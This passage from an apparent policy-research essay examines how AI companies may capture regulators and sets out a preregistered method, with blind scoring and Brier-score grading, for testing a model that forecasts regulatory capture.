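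| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Low beforehand | The government forced two models off the market for 19 days | No |

Outside elections, local opposition also blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026). But data centres differ from model testing in more than the attention they receive. They directly burden their neighbours, and local governments can refuse them permission. Neighbours and local governments might have stopped many of these projects even without national attention.

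The super PACs' behaviour suggests that the industry sees attention as a danger. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers told The Intercept that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. If companies respond by working more quietly, their visible spending could fall while their influence over technical rules grows. This is another reason to rank spending last.

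In a June 2026 interview, *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), Culpepper said that many people already want AI regulation and that a scandal could turn this into pressure on politicians. Reformers who have promoted a proposal for years can then get it passed. Culpepper expects some of the resulting rules to go too far and need correction later. The risk of capture may therefore be lowest just after a scandal and rise again when agencies write the detailed rules, as public attention moves elsewhere. Banks had much of their success against the Dodd-Frank Act at that stage.

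A stronger test would follow a single issue as attention to it changes. Researchers could count news stories about model testing each month and check whether proposed rules became stricter after coverage rose. They would have to exclude stories about the proposals themselves, because a strict proposal could cause the coverage that seems to explain it.

### How to test a forecasting model

Before looking at outcomes, researchers should publish the indicators, the events to be forecast and the exact coding rules. For job moves, a rule might be that at least 20% of the people drafting a regulation worked for a regulated company in the previous five years. Setting the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever number fits past outcomes.

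The researchers would then score old cases, drawn at random from all the rules that several agencies issued in a period whose files are now open. Starting from known scandals would leave out the uncaptured cases needed to measure false alarms. One team would score the indicators using only documents from before each decision. Another would judge whether one of the three events happened, without seeing the first team's scores. Both teams should include people who favour more regulation and people who favour less, and work from documents with company names removed. Some team members will still recognise famous cases, so the researchers should check whether the results hold when those cases are excluded.

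Finding people qualified to judge capture will be difficult. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed giving the job to inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within government. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter calls this a good start because inspectors general have the tools to trace industry influence, but worries that they are already too busy. They could collect the documents and leave the scoring to outside researchers.

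If an indicator appears in 80% of captured cases and 50% of uncaptured ones, a sample of about 100 rules, 20 of them captured, would usually be enough to detect the difference. But testing nine indicators at once makes a chance finding more likely. If all nine were useless and unrelated to each other, there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. Researchers should therefore choose the best indicators using half of the cases and check them on the other half.

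The next stage is to forecast decisions that nobody has made yet. One candidate is whether the European Commission will accept standards for the AI Act that are weaker than its own technical advisers recommend. Each forecast needs a probability and a date for judging it. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. These are the scores for the 100 invented rules in the earlier example:

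| Forecasting method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Give every rule a 20% chance | 0.160 |
| Use the common sign | 0.151 |
| Use the rare sign | 0.132 |

Forecasts based on the common sign are barely better than giving every rule the same probability. Even the rare sign leaves most of the uncertainty, so a forecast of 56% does not amount to an accusation.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a warning leads an agency to restore a requirement it was about to drop, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Researchers could publish a random half of the forecasts immediately and give the rest to an independent archive that releases them after the decisions. The archived forecasts would test the model's accuracy, and comparing the two halves would show whether warnings prevent capture.

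Several results should count against the model, and the researchers should commit to them at the start:

- Its Brier score is no better than that of a forecaster who gives every rule the average probability.
- Events to which it gives a 50% chance happen only 10% of the time.
- It works for past bank or drug rules but fails on AI rules.
- It predicts weak rules that no company asked for as well as it predicts those that a company did ask for.

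The last result would mean that the model detects badly run agencies rather than capture. Because evidence of capture can emerge years later, the researchers should also reassess the outcomes after five and ten years and compare them with the original forecasts.
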